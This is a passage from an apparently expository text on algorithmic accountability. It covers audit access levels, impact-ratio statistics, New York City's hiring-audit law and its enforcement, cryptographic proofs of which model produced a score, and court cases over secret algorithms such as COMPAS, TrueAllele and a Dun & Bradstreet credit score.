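Aggregate results can still reveal information about a single household. Suppose one query shows that 20 households in a village have an average monthly income of £1,500, and a second query, which leaves out one household, gives an average of £1,450. The total incomes are £30,000 and £27,550, so the missing household earns £2,450. Reviewers therefore have to refuse questions about small groups, watch for such pairs of queries, or add random noise to the answers. Outsiders must also trust the data holder to run the program on complete records, and an agency that controls the reviewers could reject a question that might embarrass it.

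### Seeing and controlling

The communication scholars Mike Ananny and Kate Crawford argued in 2018 that people can see how a system works and still be unable to control it. Disclosure changes little if the people who learn of a fault cannot make anyone fix it, and it can burden citizens with supervision they have neither the time nor the training to do.

Civio made errors in the BOSCO program public in 2019, as its *Towards transparency of automated decisions* recounts, but Tahirí Moreno reported in 2025 that officials still did not check refusals. Spain's data protection agency also found failures that the source code would not have shown: the ministry had denied people human intervention, had not assessed the program's impact and had not told applicants about the automated decision.

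Who receives the information therefore matters as much as how detailed it is. Dutch cities have to cooperate when a municipal ombudsman investigates, whereas campaign groups have no formal authority and must persuade someone who has it. Several critics whom de Troya and colleagues cite would design registers for ombudsmen, regulators and watchdogs instead of the general public. A claimant would then need to know only that software was involved and which of these bodies to call.

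## Audits and the access they need

An ombudsman or regulator who learns that a system exists can audit it. A useful audit has four parts: a standard the system must meet, a test that shows whether it does, an auditor with no stake in the result, and a consequence if the system fails. Many exercises that organisations call audits lack at least one. The Dutch city that described its welfare software's errors as too marginal to quantify had a risk assessment but no test. Without a standard, an auditor can report a 12 per cent error rate without anyone having to decide whether it is too high.

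The tests an auditor can run depend on what the auditor is allowed to see. Companies usually want to show as little as possible, and researchers disagree about how much access is enough.

### What each kind of access can detect

An auditor can send the system invented cases, analyse records of its past decisions, read documents about its development, or inspect its code and weights. In *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, Casper, Kolt and colleagues (2024) call being able to send the system cases "black-box access". White-box access lets the auditor examine and modify the model's inner workings, and "outside-the-box" access covers source code, documents, training data and the developer's own test results.

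An auditor who can submit invented cases to a system can change one fact and see whether the output changes, as Arcuschin and colleagues did with religion in loan applications. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (Cen and Alur, 2024) argues that every auditor should have at least this level of access. The evidence comes from the system itself, and the company can keep its model private. The auditor can run the test before the system has affected anyone, then repeat it after an update or on a different kind of model.

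Auditors who test a system with invented cases are likely to miss rare faults. If a hiring model wrongly rejects one application in 10,000, an auditor who tries 1,000 typical applications has about a 90 per cent chance of finding no wrongful rejections. Casper and colleagues point out that queries can prove a fault exists but can't prove there are none. A developer who knows the test cases can also adjust the outputs for those cases without fixing the fault.

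Records of past decisions show what happened to real applicants, including the effects of mistyped entries and staff overrides of the software. But they don't isolate the cause. If few women reach the interview stage, the reason could be the model, the recruiters or an advertisement that attracted women who were less qualified than the men. The organisation also usually chooses which records to hand over.

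Auditors can use documents to work out where to look. If an unrepresentative group labelled the training data, for example, the model may have learned their prejudices. Casper and colleagues also cite researchers who examined widely used training sets and found hateful and abusive material that others had overlooked. Of the four sources, only documents can show whether a developer knew about a problem and ignored it. But documents may be out of date, and a well-written plan doesn't show that the system works.

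Access to the weights makes the search for faults more efficient. The auditor can calculate how a small change to each input would move the output, change the inputs in the direction that makes an error more likely, and repeat until the model fails. An auditor can also train a small program to guess an applicant's sex from the model's internal calculations. If the program can't do better than chance, that is fairly good evidence that the model isn't using the applicant's sex. Success is harder to interpret, because a model can contain information that it doesn't use. Casper and colleagues describe a similar test for whether a language model tailors its answers to its users' politics.

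Cen and Alur accept that black-box tests cannot reveal developers' intentions or whether they followed good practice, but they think full access is often unnecessary. They suggest treating an audit as a hypothesis test. The auditor starts from a presumption, such as that a tool treats men and women alike, and decides in advance how much risk of wrongly accusing a company is acceptable. The auditor then needs only the extra access that would provide enough evidence to reject the presumption. Reversing the presumption puts the burden of proof on the company, much as Green's proposal puts it on government agencies.

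The two papers are closer than their titles suggest, since both argue that some audits need more than black-box access. In most cases, the standard a system is audited against should determine how much access the auditor needs. An auditor can check compliance with a limit on unequal selection rates from records alone, but needs documents to check whether developers followed a rule to test for bias before launch.

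Companies worry that auditors will leak their models. Casper and colleagues propose an interface that runs the auditor's programs on the model without letting anyone copy the weights. The auditor could first develop those programs on a mock model. Auditors could also work in a secure room at the company, as international inspectors do at nuclear sites, and follow confidentiality rules like those for financial auditors. Amsterdam arranged for outsiders to test its welfare model remotely. Courts can order an inspection when a company refuses access.

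### A selection-rate audit

The best-known audits of hiring software use outcome records to compare selection rates. A group's selection rate is the share of its applicants who advance to the next stage. Its impact ratio is that rate divided by the highest rate of any group. If software advances 30 per cent of men and 21 per cent of women, the impact ratio for women is 0.21/0.30, or 0.70. American federal guidelines generally treat a ratio below four-fifths, or 0.80, as evidence of adverse impact.

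A gap of nine percentage points could still be due to chance. The standard error of the difference between two rates is

√[ *p*₁(1 − *p*₁)/*n*₁ + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)/*n*₂ ]

where *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the rates and *n*₁ and *n*₂ are the numbers of applicants.

| | 100 men, 100 women | 1,000 men, 1,000 women |
|---|---|---|
| Men advanced | 30 | 300 |
| Women advanced | 21 | 210 |
| Difference | 9 points | 9 points |
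| Standard error | 6.1 points | 1.9 points |
| 95% interval for the difference | −3 to 21 points | 5 to 13 points |
| 95% interval for the impact ratio | 0.43 to 1.14 | 0.60 to 0.82 |

With 100 people in each group, software that treated men and women alike would produce a gap at least this large, in either direction, in about one audit in seven. With 1,000 in each group, it would do so in fewer than one audit in 100,000. The larger audit therefore leaves almost no doubt that the rates differ, but its interval for the impact ratio reaches 0.82, which leaves a little doubt about whether the true ratio is below four-fifths.

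The four-fifths benchmark does not account for sample size. Suppose the software gives every applicant the same 25 per cent chance of advancing, regardless of sex. With 100 men and 100 women, one sex's rate would still be less than four-fifths of the other's in more than a third of audits. With 1,000 of each, this would happen in less than 1 per cent of audits. In very large samples, a statistically significant difference can pass the benchmark. If software advanced 30 per cent of 100,000 men and 29 per cent of 100,000 women, the ratio would be 0.97, well above four-fifths, but 1,000 fewer women than men would advance.

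The impact ratio also doesn't measure whether the software chose the right people. If 300 men and 210 women in the larger example were qualified, and the software advanced exactly those people, it made no mistakes despite a ratio of 0.70. If 300 women were qualified, the ratio would be the same, but the software would have wrongly rejected at least 90 of them. A lottery that advanced 300 men and 300 women would have a perfect ratio of 1.00, but if 30 per cent of applicants were qualified, about 70 per cent of the people it advanced would be unqualified.

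To tell these possibilities apart, the auditor needs to know who could have done the job. Employers usually learn that only about the people they hire, which is the selective labels problem again. A low ratio is a good reason to find out which factor causes the gap and whether the job requires it.

### New York City's hiring law

Since July 2023, New York City has required audits of this kind for some hiring and promotion software. The City of New York's *Local Law 144 of 2021* (2021) and its later rules allow an employer to use a covered tool only if an independent auditor has tested it within the past year. The auditor must calculate impact ratios by sex, by race or ethnicity, and for combinations of the two. The employer must publish a summary on its website and notify candidates who live in the city at least ten business days before using the tool. Candidates may ask for another selection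 process, but the employer doesn't have to provide one.

New York City's Local Law 144 sets no minimum impact ratio. In one of the city's sample tables, a tool that scores applicants for "culture fit" has an impact ratio of 0.33 for Asian women. An employer could publish that figure and keep using the tool without violating the law, although rejected applicants could still sue for discrimination. An employer that skips the audit, however, faces a penalty of up to $500 for a first violation and up to $1,500 for each later one. Each day of use counts as a separate violation, so a year of daily use could in theory cost more than $500,000.

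Some of the required ratios are calculated from very few people. Another sample table includes 17 Native American women, of whom the tool selected seven, for a ratio of 0.789. One more selection would have raised it to 0.90. Auditors may leave out groups that make up less than 2 per cent of the data if they explain why and still publish the group's size and rate. This avoids meaningless ratios but gives the smallest groups the least protection.

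For tools that give scores, the auditor compares the share of each group that scores above the median for all applicants. This can miss a gap at the top of the ranking. Suppose 500 men and 500 women apply, and 250 of each score above the median, so the impact ratio is 1.00. If the employer interviews only the top 50, and 40 of those are men, women's selection rate is a quarter of men's.

Employers can also share an audit that combines data from several users of the same tool, as long as each employer already using the tool contributes its own records. Suppose the tool advances 30 of 100 men and 15 of 100 women at one employer, a ratio of 0.50, and 270 of 900 men and 270 of 900 women at the other employers combined. The ratio for all the employers together is 0.95, so the first employer's applicants would see no sign of the problem. Galdon Clavell and González Sendino built software to carry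 out these audits. Their paper, *What we learned while automating bias detection in AI hiring systems* (2025), also lists the data requirements, the choice of groups and the impact ratios among the law's difficulties.

### Deciding whether the law applies

The law covers a tool that "substantially" assists or replaces an employer's discretion. The city's rules interpret this narrowly, so the law applies only if the employer relies on the tool's output alone, gives it more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule other conclusions, including a person's. For example, the law applies if a tool's score counts for 40 per cent of the decision and two interviews count for 30 per cent each, but not if all three count equally.

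Few recruiters assign exact weights, and employers judge for themselves whether their tools qualify. An employer can decide that it needs no audit on the grounds that its recruiters consider the score alongside everything else. As with the word "solely" in Article 22 of the GDPR, a person's involvement can take a tool outside the law even if that person usually follows the software, as participants in the University of Washington hiring experiment did.

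*Null Compliance* (2024), by Lucas Wright and colleagues, examined how employers had responded to the law. Student investigators checked the websites of 391 employers and found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to candidates. The other employers may have broken the law, used no such software, or decided that the law didn't cover it. Outsiders cannot tell which, a situation the study calls "null compliance". Nearly all the published audits reported impact ratios above 0.80. Wright and colleagues suggest that employers' discretion may explain this too, since an employer with a bad result has a reason to decide that its tool isn't covered.

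The Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP), which enforces the law, did little to resolve the uncertainty. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that in December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, called DCWP's enforcement "ineffective". The fullest summary is *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* by Timko and Schmidt, whose consultancy sells help with the audits the law requires. The Comptroller's staff made test calls to the city's complaints line. Most never reached DCWP, and an operator told one caller to complain to the employer accused of breaking the law.

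DCWP reviewed 32 companies and found hardly any violations. The Comptroller's staff looked at the same companies and identified 17 potential violations, concerning the quality of the audits, the auditors' independence, the data and the published results. All 32 companies came from lists of employers that had published audits, so the review could not detect employers that had failed to publish a required audit.

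DCWP replied that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance and that it relied mainly on complaints because its resources were limited. It accepted 10 of the 13 recommendations in full and one in part, but refused to investigate why it received so few complaints or to set up a process for finding violations without them. Waiting for complaints is a poor way to enforce this law because rejected applicants rarely know that software was involved.

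DCWP has since gained a new commissioner, Samuel Levine. The Chief's *As AI threatens workers, NYC moves towards regulation and protections* reported in October 2026 that he wanted to regulate AI partly by enforcing existing laws. WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City*, a law firm alert from November 2026, says the agency now has more money, more staff and a new research and analytics division. The firm advises companies to list all their automated hiring tools. More inspectors could find employers that never commissioned an audit, but the narrow definition would still exclude many tools.

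Since January 2026, Illinois employers may not use AI that has a discriminatory effect in employment decisions, or use zip codes as a proxy for protected groups, according to the National Law Review's *States Take Aim at AI in Employment Decisions* (2026). But Illinois doesn't require the annual published test that New York does. A law that combined the two states' requirements would give applicants both the evidence and a rule to enforce.

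### Who chooses the auditor

New York's rules bar auditors who helped develop, distribute or use the tool, work for the employer or vendor, or have a significant financial interest in either. But the employer or vendor can still choose the auditor and pay the fee. Cen and Alur call an auditor hired this way "external", and reserve "third-party" for regulators, journalists and others whom the audited organisation hasn't hired. An external auditor who reports bad results may lose the client to a more lenient competitor. Cen and Alur note that in financial auditing, American and British public bodies oversee the auditors.

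In 2026 California Governor Gavin Newsom signed Assembly Bill 1405, which creates a state registry of AI auditors with standards for independence, transparency and integrity, according to CIO Dive. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 1405 (Bauer-Kahan)* (2025) describes an earlier version, in which auditors would enrol with the state's Government Operations Agency and meet minimum standards when they carried out audits under state law. A March 2026 version also prohibited conflicts of interest and unauthorised disclosure and had the agency manage reports of misconduct, according to *California AB 1405 (AI auditors)* in AGORA, a database of AI laws.

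Registered auditors risk losing their registration if they approve a tool dishonestly, but they still face pressure to please whoever pays them. Removing that pressure would require a regulator to assign auditors or pay them from a common fund.

### Proving which model produced a score

An audit covers only the version the auditor tested. A vendor could show the auditor one model and use another on applicants, or change the model a week later. In *Accountable Algorithms* (2017), Joshua Kroll and colleagues proposed cryptographic methods that could expose such a switch without making the model public.

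The developer first publishes a commitment to the model, which is a short string of characters made by running the model file and a long random number through a public calculation called a hash function. Changing a single weight produces a different string, and nobody knows a practical way to find a second model that matches the first string. An auditor who has seen the model can therefore confirm that the published string belongs to it. Without the random number, outsiders could identify the model by hashing every plausible points table until one matched.

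A zero-knowledge proof then shows that a particular score came from the committed model, without revealing the weights. The lender with the secret points rule gave the applicant three points for one missed payment and a new address. To prove this score, the lender shows that it knows two weights and a random number that produce the published string, and that these weights give this applicant three points.

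In many such systems, the software turns the steps of the calculation into a claim that two polynomials, which are sums of powers of *x*, are equal for every value of *x*. The developer commits to the polynomials, and the checker then picks a random value of *x* and asks for their values there. Two different polynomials of degree one million can agree at no more than a million values of *x*. If the checker chooses from 2¹²⁸ possible values, a false claim has less than one chance in 10³² of passing. The software also adds random terms so that the answers reveal nothing about the weights.

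The scores can still reveal the point values. If an applicant who got three points for one missed payment and one change of address meets someone who got four points for two missed payments alone, the applicant can work out that a missed payment adds two points and a move adds one. A proof therefore protects a complex model better than it protects a short points table.

These proofs take much more computing than the scores themselves. In 2021, a system called zkCNN needed about 88 seconds to prove one output of an image network with 15 million weights, though checking the proof took less than a tenth of a second. In *zkLLM* (2024), Sun, Li and Zhang reported proofs for language models with 13 billion weights in under 15 minutes each. At 15 minutes per decision, 1,000 applications would take 250 hours of computing. A lender could reduce this time by committing to every score and proving only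 a random sample that the regulator chooses afterwards. Proofs for a simple credit score would also take far less computing.

Commitments would be useful even without the proofs. A register could publish the string for each version of a program beside the date of its last audit, and a regulator with access to the live system could check whether it matches the published string. Commitments could also help with random draws like the one Madrid uses to pick selection panels. The government would commit to a secret number before the draw, then combine it with a number drawn in public, so that neither number alone determined the result.

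A valid proof shows only that the lender applied the committed model to the stated inputs. If the model deducts points from women, the proof will still be valid. A lender could in principle also prove that it calculated an impact ratio correctly, but it might have chosen which records to include. It might also prove that it calculated an applicant's score correctly, then let an employee decide on other grounds.

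The proof also doesn't establish that the inputs are true. If a clerk enters an income of £1,200 instead of £2,100, the proof will be valid for the wrong income. The tax office could digitally sign the income figure so that the lender couldn't alter it, but the signature would still be valid if the tax office had made the mistake.

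## Trade secrecy and the ways courts deal with it

Audits and cryptographic proofs need the cooperation of the model's owner, and owners often refuse, claiming the model is a trade secret. Some judges have accepted the secrecy and added warnings. Others have ordered disclosure to a few people under strict conditions, or questioned whether a public body may rely on a secret system.

### From a request to an order

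The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2016/943 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2016) sets three conditions for information to count as a trade secret. People who normally deal with that kind of information must not generally know it or have ready access to it. It must have commercial value because it is secret. Whoever lawfully controls it must have taken reasonable steps to keep it secret.

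The lender that adds two points for a missed payment and one for a new address would meet the first condition if other lenders did not know its rule. It would meet the second only if rivals would gain from knowing the rule, so a lender that only feared embarrassment would fail. A ministry with no competitors, like the one behind BOSCO, would also struggle to meet the second condition. The lender would meet the third if only a few employees, all with confidentiality agreements, could open the file.

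Trade-secret law doesn't give the owner a monopoly. WIPO, the United Nations agency for intellectual property, notes that the directive allows people to discover a secret independently or by testing a product they lawfully possess. A patent gives a temporary monopoly, but the inventor has to publish the invention. Companies can use both kinds of protection. Cybergenetics, an American company that makes DNA software, has patented its program but left the source code out of the patent documents.

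In Europe, a dispute over a score usually begins when an applicant asks a company to explain it. If the company refuses because the answer would reveal a secret, the applicant can complain to the data protection authority, and either side can take the authority's decision to court. In an American criminal case, the defence asks the trial judge to order disclosure. The judge or authority then has to decide whether the information is really secret, how much the person needs it, and whether restricted disclosure would be enough, and any order has to be enforced.

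The directive lets judges limit who sees secret documents, close hearings and black out parts of a published judgment. At least one person from each side, and that side's lawyers, must still have access. But these rules cover only lawsuits about the theft or misuse of secrets. They don't guarantee that an applicant who was refused credit because of a secret formula can see the evidence, as they would for a company accused of stealing that formula.

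### The case for secrecy and the case against a privilege

Mark Perlin, who co-founded Cybergenetics, defended keeping its code secret in a murder prosecution that led to the New Jersey Appellate Division's *State of New Jersey v. Corey Pickett* (2021). He said at least ten other groups had developed similar software, and that anyone who obtained the code could sell it to them. The worry is that copying could discourage investment. If a company spends £2 million developing a program and a rival can copy it for £20,000, the rival can charge much less, and the next company may decide not to develop anything.

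This argument justifies keeping code from competitors but is a weaker reason for keeping it from a defendant. Ram (2018) goes further in *Innovating Criminal Justice*, arguing that secrecy is unnecessary for producing good criminal justice tools.

In the same year, the legal scholar Rebecca Wexler argued in *Life, Liberty, and Trade Secrets* that American courts should not recognise a trade-secret privilege in criminal cases. A privilege is a rule that lets someone withhold relevant evidence from a trial, as lawyers can with their clients' confidences. Wexler argues that this one lacks a historical basis, harms defendants and isn't needed to protect the secret's owner. It also protects companies more than ordinary trade-secret law, which punishes people who take or misuse a secret but doesn't stop an expert from examining it for a trial.

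Companies can reply that every additional expert makes a leak more likely, and that a program used in thousands of prosecutions could attract hundreds of requests. But businesses that sue each other over software, often direct competitors, already exchange source code under court orders, and a defendant's expert has less reason to copy the product than a competitor does. Courts can also exclude experts who work for a rival, a restriction both sides in the New Jersey case were willing to accept.

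### COMPAS with a warning attached

In *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed judges to use a risk score calculated by a secret method at sentencing. Prosecutors believed Loomis had driven the car in a drive-by shooting. He denied involvement but pleaded guilty to two lesser charges, fleeing a traffic officer and driving a vehicle without the owner's consent. His pre-sentence report included a COMPAS assessment that rated him high-risk on all three scales. The trial judge ruled out probation, citing the assessment, the seriousness of the crime and Loomis's history, and sentenced him to six years in prison followed by five under supervision.

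Loomis argued that he had a right to be sentenced on accurate information, and that he couldn't check his score's accuracy because its developer, Northpointe, would not say how it weighed the factors. The Wisconsin Supreme Court disagreed. Earlier courts had objected to sentences that relied on reports the defendant never saw, but Loomis had the same copy as the judge, who didn't know the formula either. The report listed 21 questions and answers, mostly about his criminal record, and he could verify them. He could also argue that other facts showed the score to be wrong.

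The secrecy also left a gap in the court's reasoning. Loomis said COMPAS treated being male as a risk factor. The state said COMPAS gave men and women the same assessment and then compared each person with others of the same sex. Neither side could prove its account. The judges still held that using sex made the scores more accurate, although they did not know how COMPAS used it.

Under the court's limits, a judge may not use the score to decide whether someone goes to prison or for how long, or as the deciding factor in whether someone can be safely supervised in the community. The judge must also give other reasons that independently support the sentence. Using the score to rule out probation looks very close to the first forbidden use, but the court accepted it here because the trial judge had given other reasons and said the sentence would have been the same without COMPAS. That made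 the case a poor test of what happens when a secret score changes a sentence. The United States Supreme Court later declined to hear it.

Pre-sentence reports with a COMPAS score must now include written warnings that the weights are secret, that the scores describe groups rather than individuals, and that some studies suggest the tool may disproportionately rate minority offenders as high-risk. The warnings must also state that COMPAS was not designed for sentencing and that nobody had yet validated it on Wisconsin's population. They may make judges more cautious about every score, but judges can't use them to identify which scores are too high.

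Checking the inputs alone can be of little help, as it was for Glenn Rodriguez, the New York prisoner who was denied parole after a COMPAS error. He found a wrong answer in his assessment but could not show how much it had raised his score, because the weights were secret. The parole board might reasonably have ignored an error that added one point out of ten, but an error that added five might have decided the case. If the tool had been the Public Safety Assessment, whose weights are published, his lawyer could have calculated the effect in a minute.

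### Houston's teachers

Houston's school district rated teachers partly with EVAAS, a program from the software company SAS that estimates how much a teacher has improved pupils' test results. Teachers could lose their jobs over low ratings. SAS kept the calculation secret from the teachers and the district. Even known mistakes were difficult to correct. The district said that changing one teacher's data would mean rerunning the analysis for everybody, which could alter other teachers' ratings.

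The teachers' union sued, and in 2017 a federal judge, Stephen Smith, let its claim of unfair procedure go to trial because the teachers had no meaningful way to check their scores. He did not order SAS to publish anything. He reasoned that when a public agency makes high-stakes employment decisions with an algorithm too secret to challenge, the right remedy is to overturn the policy and leave the trade secret protected. The district settled later that year and agreed not to dismiss teachers over scores they could not verify.

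Loomis could check most of what went into his score, and the trial judge had other grounds for the sentence. The Houston teachers, by contrast, could not reproduce their ratings, which could be the main reason for dismissal. Smith's remedy also avoids the argument about copying, since SAS loses a customer but keeps its formula secret. The remedy works only against public bodies, because private employers do not owe their staff constitutional due process.

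### The source code of a DNA test

The New Jersey case began with a fatal shooting in Jersey City in 2017. Police recovered a revolver and a ski mask along the route Corey Pickett took as he fled. The DNA on the gun was unsuitable for traditional analysis, so prosecutors sent the data to Cybergenetics. Its program, TrueAllele, identified Pickett as a source of the DNA on both the gun and the mask.

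TrueAllele reports a likelihood ratio:

LR = P(data | the suspect contributed) / P(data | an unrelated person contributed instead)

A likelihood ratio of 1,000 means the DNA data are 1,000 times more probable if the suspect contributed than if a stranger did. The ratio has no true value to check it against, unlike a breathalyser reading, which police can check against a blood test. It depends on the program's assumptions about how DNA degrades, mixes and picks up contamination. The defence therefore asked for the source code before cross-examining Perlin on whether the method was reliable enough to present to a jury.

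Cybergenetics offered to let the defence expert, Nathaniel Adams, read the code under supervision on a computer that the company supplied, taking notes only by hand. He would also have to accept automatic liability of $1 million for a breach. Perlin himself estimated that reading the 170,000 lines at ten lines an hour would take about eight and a half years. Adams objected that he also needed to run the code and consult specialists in biology and statistics.

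Pickett's lawyers proposed a protective order instead, a court order that lets named people use secret material for one case and punishes them if they disclose it. Under their proposal, the expert could run software on a separate computer and copy short passages of code into a report, and the court would keep the material under seal. The trial judge refused the request for the code in June 2020, but the New Jersey Appellate Division reversed that decision in February 2021 and told the judge to write a protective order. It pointed out that a federal court's model order for patent cases had no automatic fine and let experts print parts of the code.

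Defendants in New Jersey must show a particular need for access. The trial judge considers whether the request has a rational basis (preferably supported by an expert), how specific it is, how the court can protect the company's property, and anything else unique to the case.

Earlier inspections had persuaded the judges that code review was worthwhile. New Jersey's Supreme Court had ordered the release of a breathalyser's code, and reviewers found significant errors in it. In New York, Adams examined FST, a DNA program that the city had used in thousands of prosecutions. According to Upturn, a technology policy group that filed a brief in Pickett's case, he found coding errors and discovered that the program didn't follow the method its validation studies had tested. The court's third example was STRmix, a competitor of TrueAllele, though STRmix (2021) responded that some of the briefs gave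 incorrect information about its software.

Eighteen other courts had already refused such requests for TrueAllele's code. The New Jersey judges called these rulings a "house of cards". The first ruling, in Pennsylvania in 2012, relied on two published validation studies that Perlin had co-written, and later courts relied on that ruling. Upturn also noted that the version of TrueAllele used in Pickett's case was newer than every validation study the company and the prosecutors had cited.

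Few courts have followed New Jersey. Cybergenetics' *TrueAllele® Source Code*, the company's own list of rulings, covers 24 state cases up to February 2026. It shows a protective order for access in only two of them, Pickett's and one in Virginia. A Georgia court refused access that February. The following month, the Third Circuit, the federal appeals court covering New Jersey and Pennsylvania, approved the use of TrueAllele evidence without code review in *United States of America v. Hunter Ryan Anderson* (2026).

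The evidence in Anderson's case was better than in the 2012 ruling. The National Law Review reports 42 validation studies, eight of them peer-reviewed, and a false-positive rate of 0.005 per cent, or one in 20,000. Five unaffiliated programs had also produced a ratio similar to TrueAllele's. Forensic Magazine's *How Courts Decide When Computer DNA Evidence is Reliable*, an account from the company's side, adds that the defence had the validation data, the DNA data from the case and a computer for running the software, but ran no tests of its own.

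The argument that Anderson needed the code is weaker because he had not used the access he already had. But trials on laboratory mixtures, like other black-box tests, could miss an error that appears only with an unusual sample. A sensible court order would let the defence run the program first, then see the relevant code if the results gave cause for concern or if the prosecution relied on a version that nobody outside the company had tested.

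### What hiring suits have brought out

Rejected job applicants often don't even know which software assessed them. In 2023 Derek Mobley sued Workday, whose software many large employers use to handle applications, alleging discrimination by race, age and disability. He said he had applied for more than 100 jobs through the software without success. Workday denies the allegations. In May 2025 a federal judge in California allowed the age claim to proceed on behalf of other applicants over 40. Two months later she ordered Workday to identify the customers that had switched on certain AI features. That list can help applicants learn whether the software might have screened them, but it does not show how the software ranked anyone.

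In January 2026 two job applicants sued Eightfold, another hiring software company, in California, arguing that its scores for candidates count as consumer reports under a federal law that also covers credit files. If the courts agree, applicants could see the information held about them and dispute mistakes before an employer rejected their applications. They could correct a wrong job title, but like Rodriguez they might still not know how much the error had affected their scores.

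### A phone contract for ten euros a month

European law gives people a more direct right to an explanation. In the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet assessed a woman, identified as CK, automatically and found her not creditworthy enough. A mobile phone operator then refused her a €10-a-month contract.

CK complained to the Austrian data protection authority, which ordered the agency to explain the logic of the assessment. The agency went to court, claiming a trade secret. It had told CK that it gave certain social and demographic data about her "equal weighting". The information it sent her also showed a very good credit standing, which contradicted the result that had lost her the contract.

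In October 2019 Austria's Federal Administrative Court found that the agency had broken the GDPR by failing to give CK meaningful information. That decision became final, but the agency sent her nothing more, and the City of Vienna refused to enforce it, saying the agency had already done enough. CK sued again. The Vienna court appointed an expert, who said CK needed at least the personal data used, the formula, the value the agency had assigned her on each factor, and the ranges within which different data received the same value. The expert also wanted the agency to provide a list of scores calculated by the same rule in the six months before and after hers, so that she could verify this information.

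The Vienna court asked the Court of Justice of the European Union how much of this the law required. On 27 February 2025 the Court of Justice held that people subject to an automated decision have a right to an explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to their data, so that they can give their point of view and contest the decision. The explanation must be concise and intelligible, so a company cannot simply send a complex formula or describe every step of the calculation. The company must provide an explanation even if the system is complicated.

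A national court may find it sufficient for the company to explain how different data would have changed the result, similar to the counterfactual explanations that Wachter and colleagues proposed. If the Vienna court confirmed that the score the agency sent CK differed from the one behind the refusal, the agency also had to explain why.

A company that claims a trade secret must give the information to the data protection authority or the court, which then weighs the interests and decides how much the applicant may see. A country can't fix the result of that weighing in advance, so the judges rejected an Austrian rule that generally denied access whenever it would compromise a business secret.

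### Explained but not verified

The Vienna court had asked whether the explanation must let the applicant check that it is true, but the judges left this requirement out of their definition. CK has a separate right to see her personal data, so she can find out whether the agency has the wrong birth date. She can also insist on an explanation of the procedure the agency "actually" applied, but she may be unable to tell whether the explanation she receives describes that procedure.

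The expert's list of other people's scores would have helped check the agency's explanation of a score. Suppose the agency says a recent move lowered an applicant's score by ten points. If the list includes two people with the same score who differ only in how recently they moved, the explanation is false, at least for them. But the list contains other people's data, so under the ruling it goes first to the authority or court, which may withhold it from the applicant.

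European data protection authorities can demand whatever information they need, and they could rerun a disputed case themselves. However, the procedure for handling trade secrets starts only when a company claims to have one. A company that sends a brief, plausible but false explanation may never have to show anyone its formula unless the applicant becomes suspicious and complains. CK had an unusually clear reason for suspicion, because the explanation she received contradicted the result.

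The right also applies only to automated decisions, in the broad sense that *SCHUFA* gave the term. An applicant may therefore lose the right if an employee really weighs the score against other evidence, even though a faulty score could still have influenced the employee.

### Who can afford each remedy

| Remedy | What it allows | Who can usually afford it |
|---|---|---|
| Warning to the judge | Arguing that the score deserves little weight | Anyone with a lawyer |
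| Closed inspection | Reading the code under supervision | Few defendants, if reading takes years and a breach costs $1 million |
| Protective order | Running the code and sharing it with named experts | Companies and well-funded public defenders |
| Neutral expert or authority | Having someone else check the explanation | Most people, if the public pays |
| Contract terms | Testing and inspection that the buyer has arranged in advance | Large public buyers |
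| Refusing secret systems | Reading the rule directly | Buyers with a good open alternative |

At an assumed fee of $200 an hour, reading every line of TrueAllele's code would cost about $3.4 million. A targeted review of 100 hours would cost $20,000, which a public defender might be able to fund for a murder case. CK's phone contract was worth €120 a year, so hiring a private expert would not have made financial sense for her. Someone in her position needs an authority or a court that will examine the system at public expense.

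One review can help many defendants if its findings become public. The Legal Aid Society, New York City's main public defender, obtained access to FST's code, and a federal judge later unsealed it. A strict protective order may prevent this. Pickett's lawyers offered to use the material only for his defence, so another defendant facing the same software might have to pay for a second review. Judges could reduce repeat reviews by letting experts report any serious fault to other courts without quoting the code.

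Agencies have the most bargaining power before they sign a contract. They can require the vendor to give auditors the weights and test results, report every new version, and waive secrecy when someone contests a decision. If the vendor charged an extra £50,000 for these terms and the agency made 100,000 decisions with the software, the terms would add 50 pence to the cost of each decision. Wisconsin's corrections department was in a good position to ask for such terms when it chose COMPAS for the whole state in 2012. A small county has much less bargaining power unless it buys jointly with others.

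Buyers lose little by refusing a secret system when an open one works about as well. Comparisons of COMPAS with simple formulas suggest that this is true for predicting arrest. Refusing is harder for DNA mixtures, which no table of points can analyse, though laboratories can consider open-source programs such as EuroForMix. Private employers and phone companies have less reason to refuse, because the secrecy mostly harms applicants, who have no say in the choice of software.

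## Amsterdam's welfare model: the remedies tried together

Amsterdam began designing a model called Smart Check in 2019 to select welfare applications for investigation. Because the city built the software itself, it had no vendor's trade secret to protect. It used a readable model, had staff check the flagged applications, tested for bias, consulted welfare recipients, published a register entry and gave journalists the code. It still abandoned the project after a pilot in 2023.

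Dutch officials had good reason to be careful. The national government had used an algorithm to build risk profiles and wrongly accused nearly 35,000 parents of childcare benefits fraud, most of them migrants or the children of migrants. The government resigned over the scandal in 2021.

### How Smart Check chose applications

In Amsterdam, a caseworker reads each welfare application and passes suspicious ones to investigators, who can demand bank records, summon the applicant or visit the home unannounced. This can delay payments. According to a city adviser's figures in Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam’s High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025), more than half of these investigations find no wrongdoing. Smart Check was meant to take over the selection from caseworkers, flag fewer people and be right more often. Trouw's *Amsterdam Wanted To Use AI To Make Social Assistance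 Fairer* (2025) explains that the stated aim was to keep people out of debt, since recipients have to repay money they were not entitled to. The city expected to save €2.4 million a year and spare up to 125 people from debt collection.

The model was an explainable boosting machine, which scores an application by adding up values from a readable curve for each factor. It used 15 factors, including assets, earlier benefits and the number of addresses on file. The developers left out gender, nationality and age, and tried to avoid stand-ins for them such as postcodes. Smart Check flagged applications that scored above 0.56.

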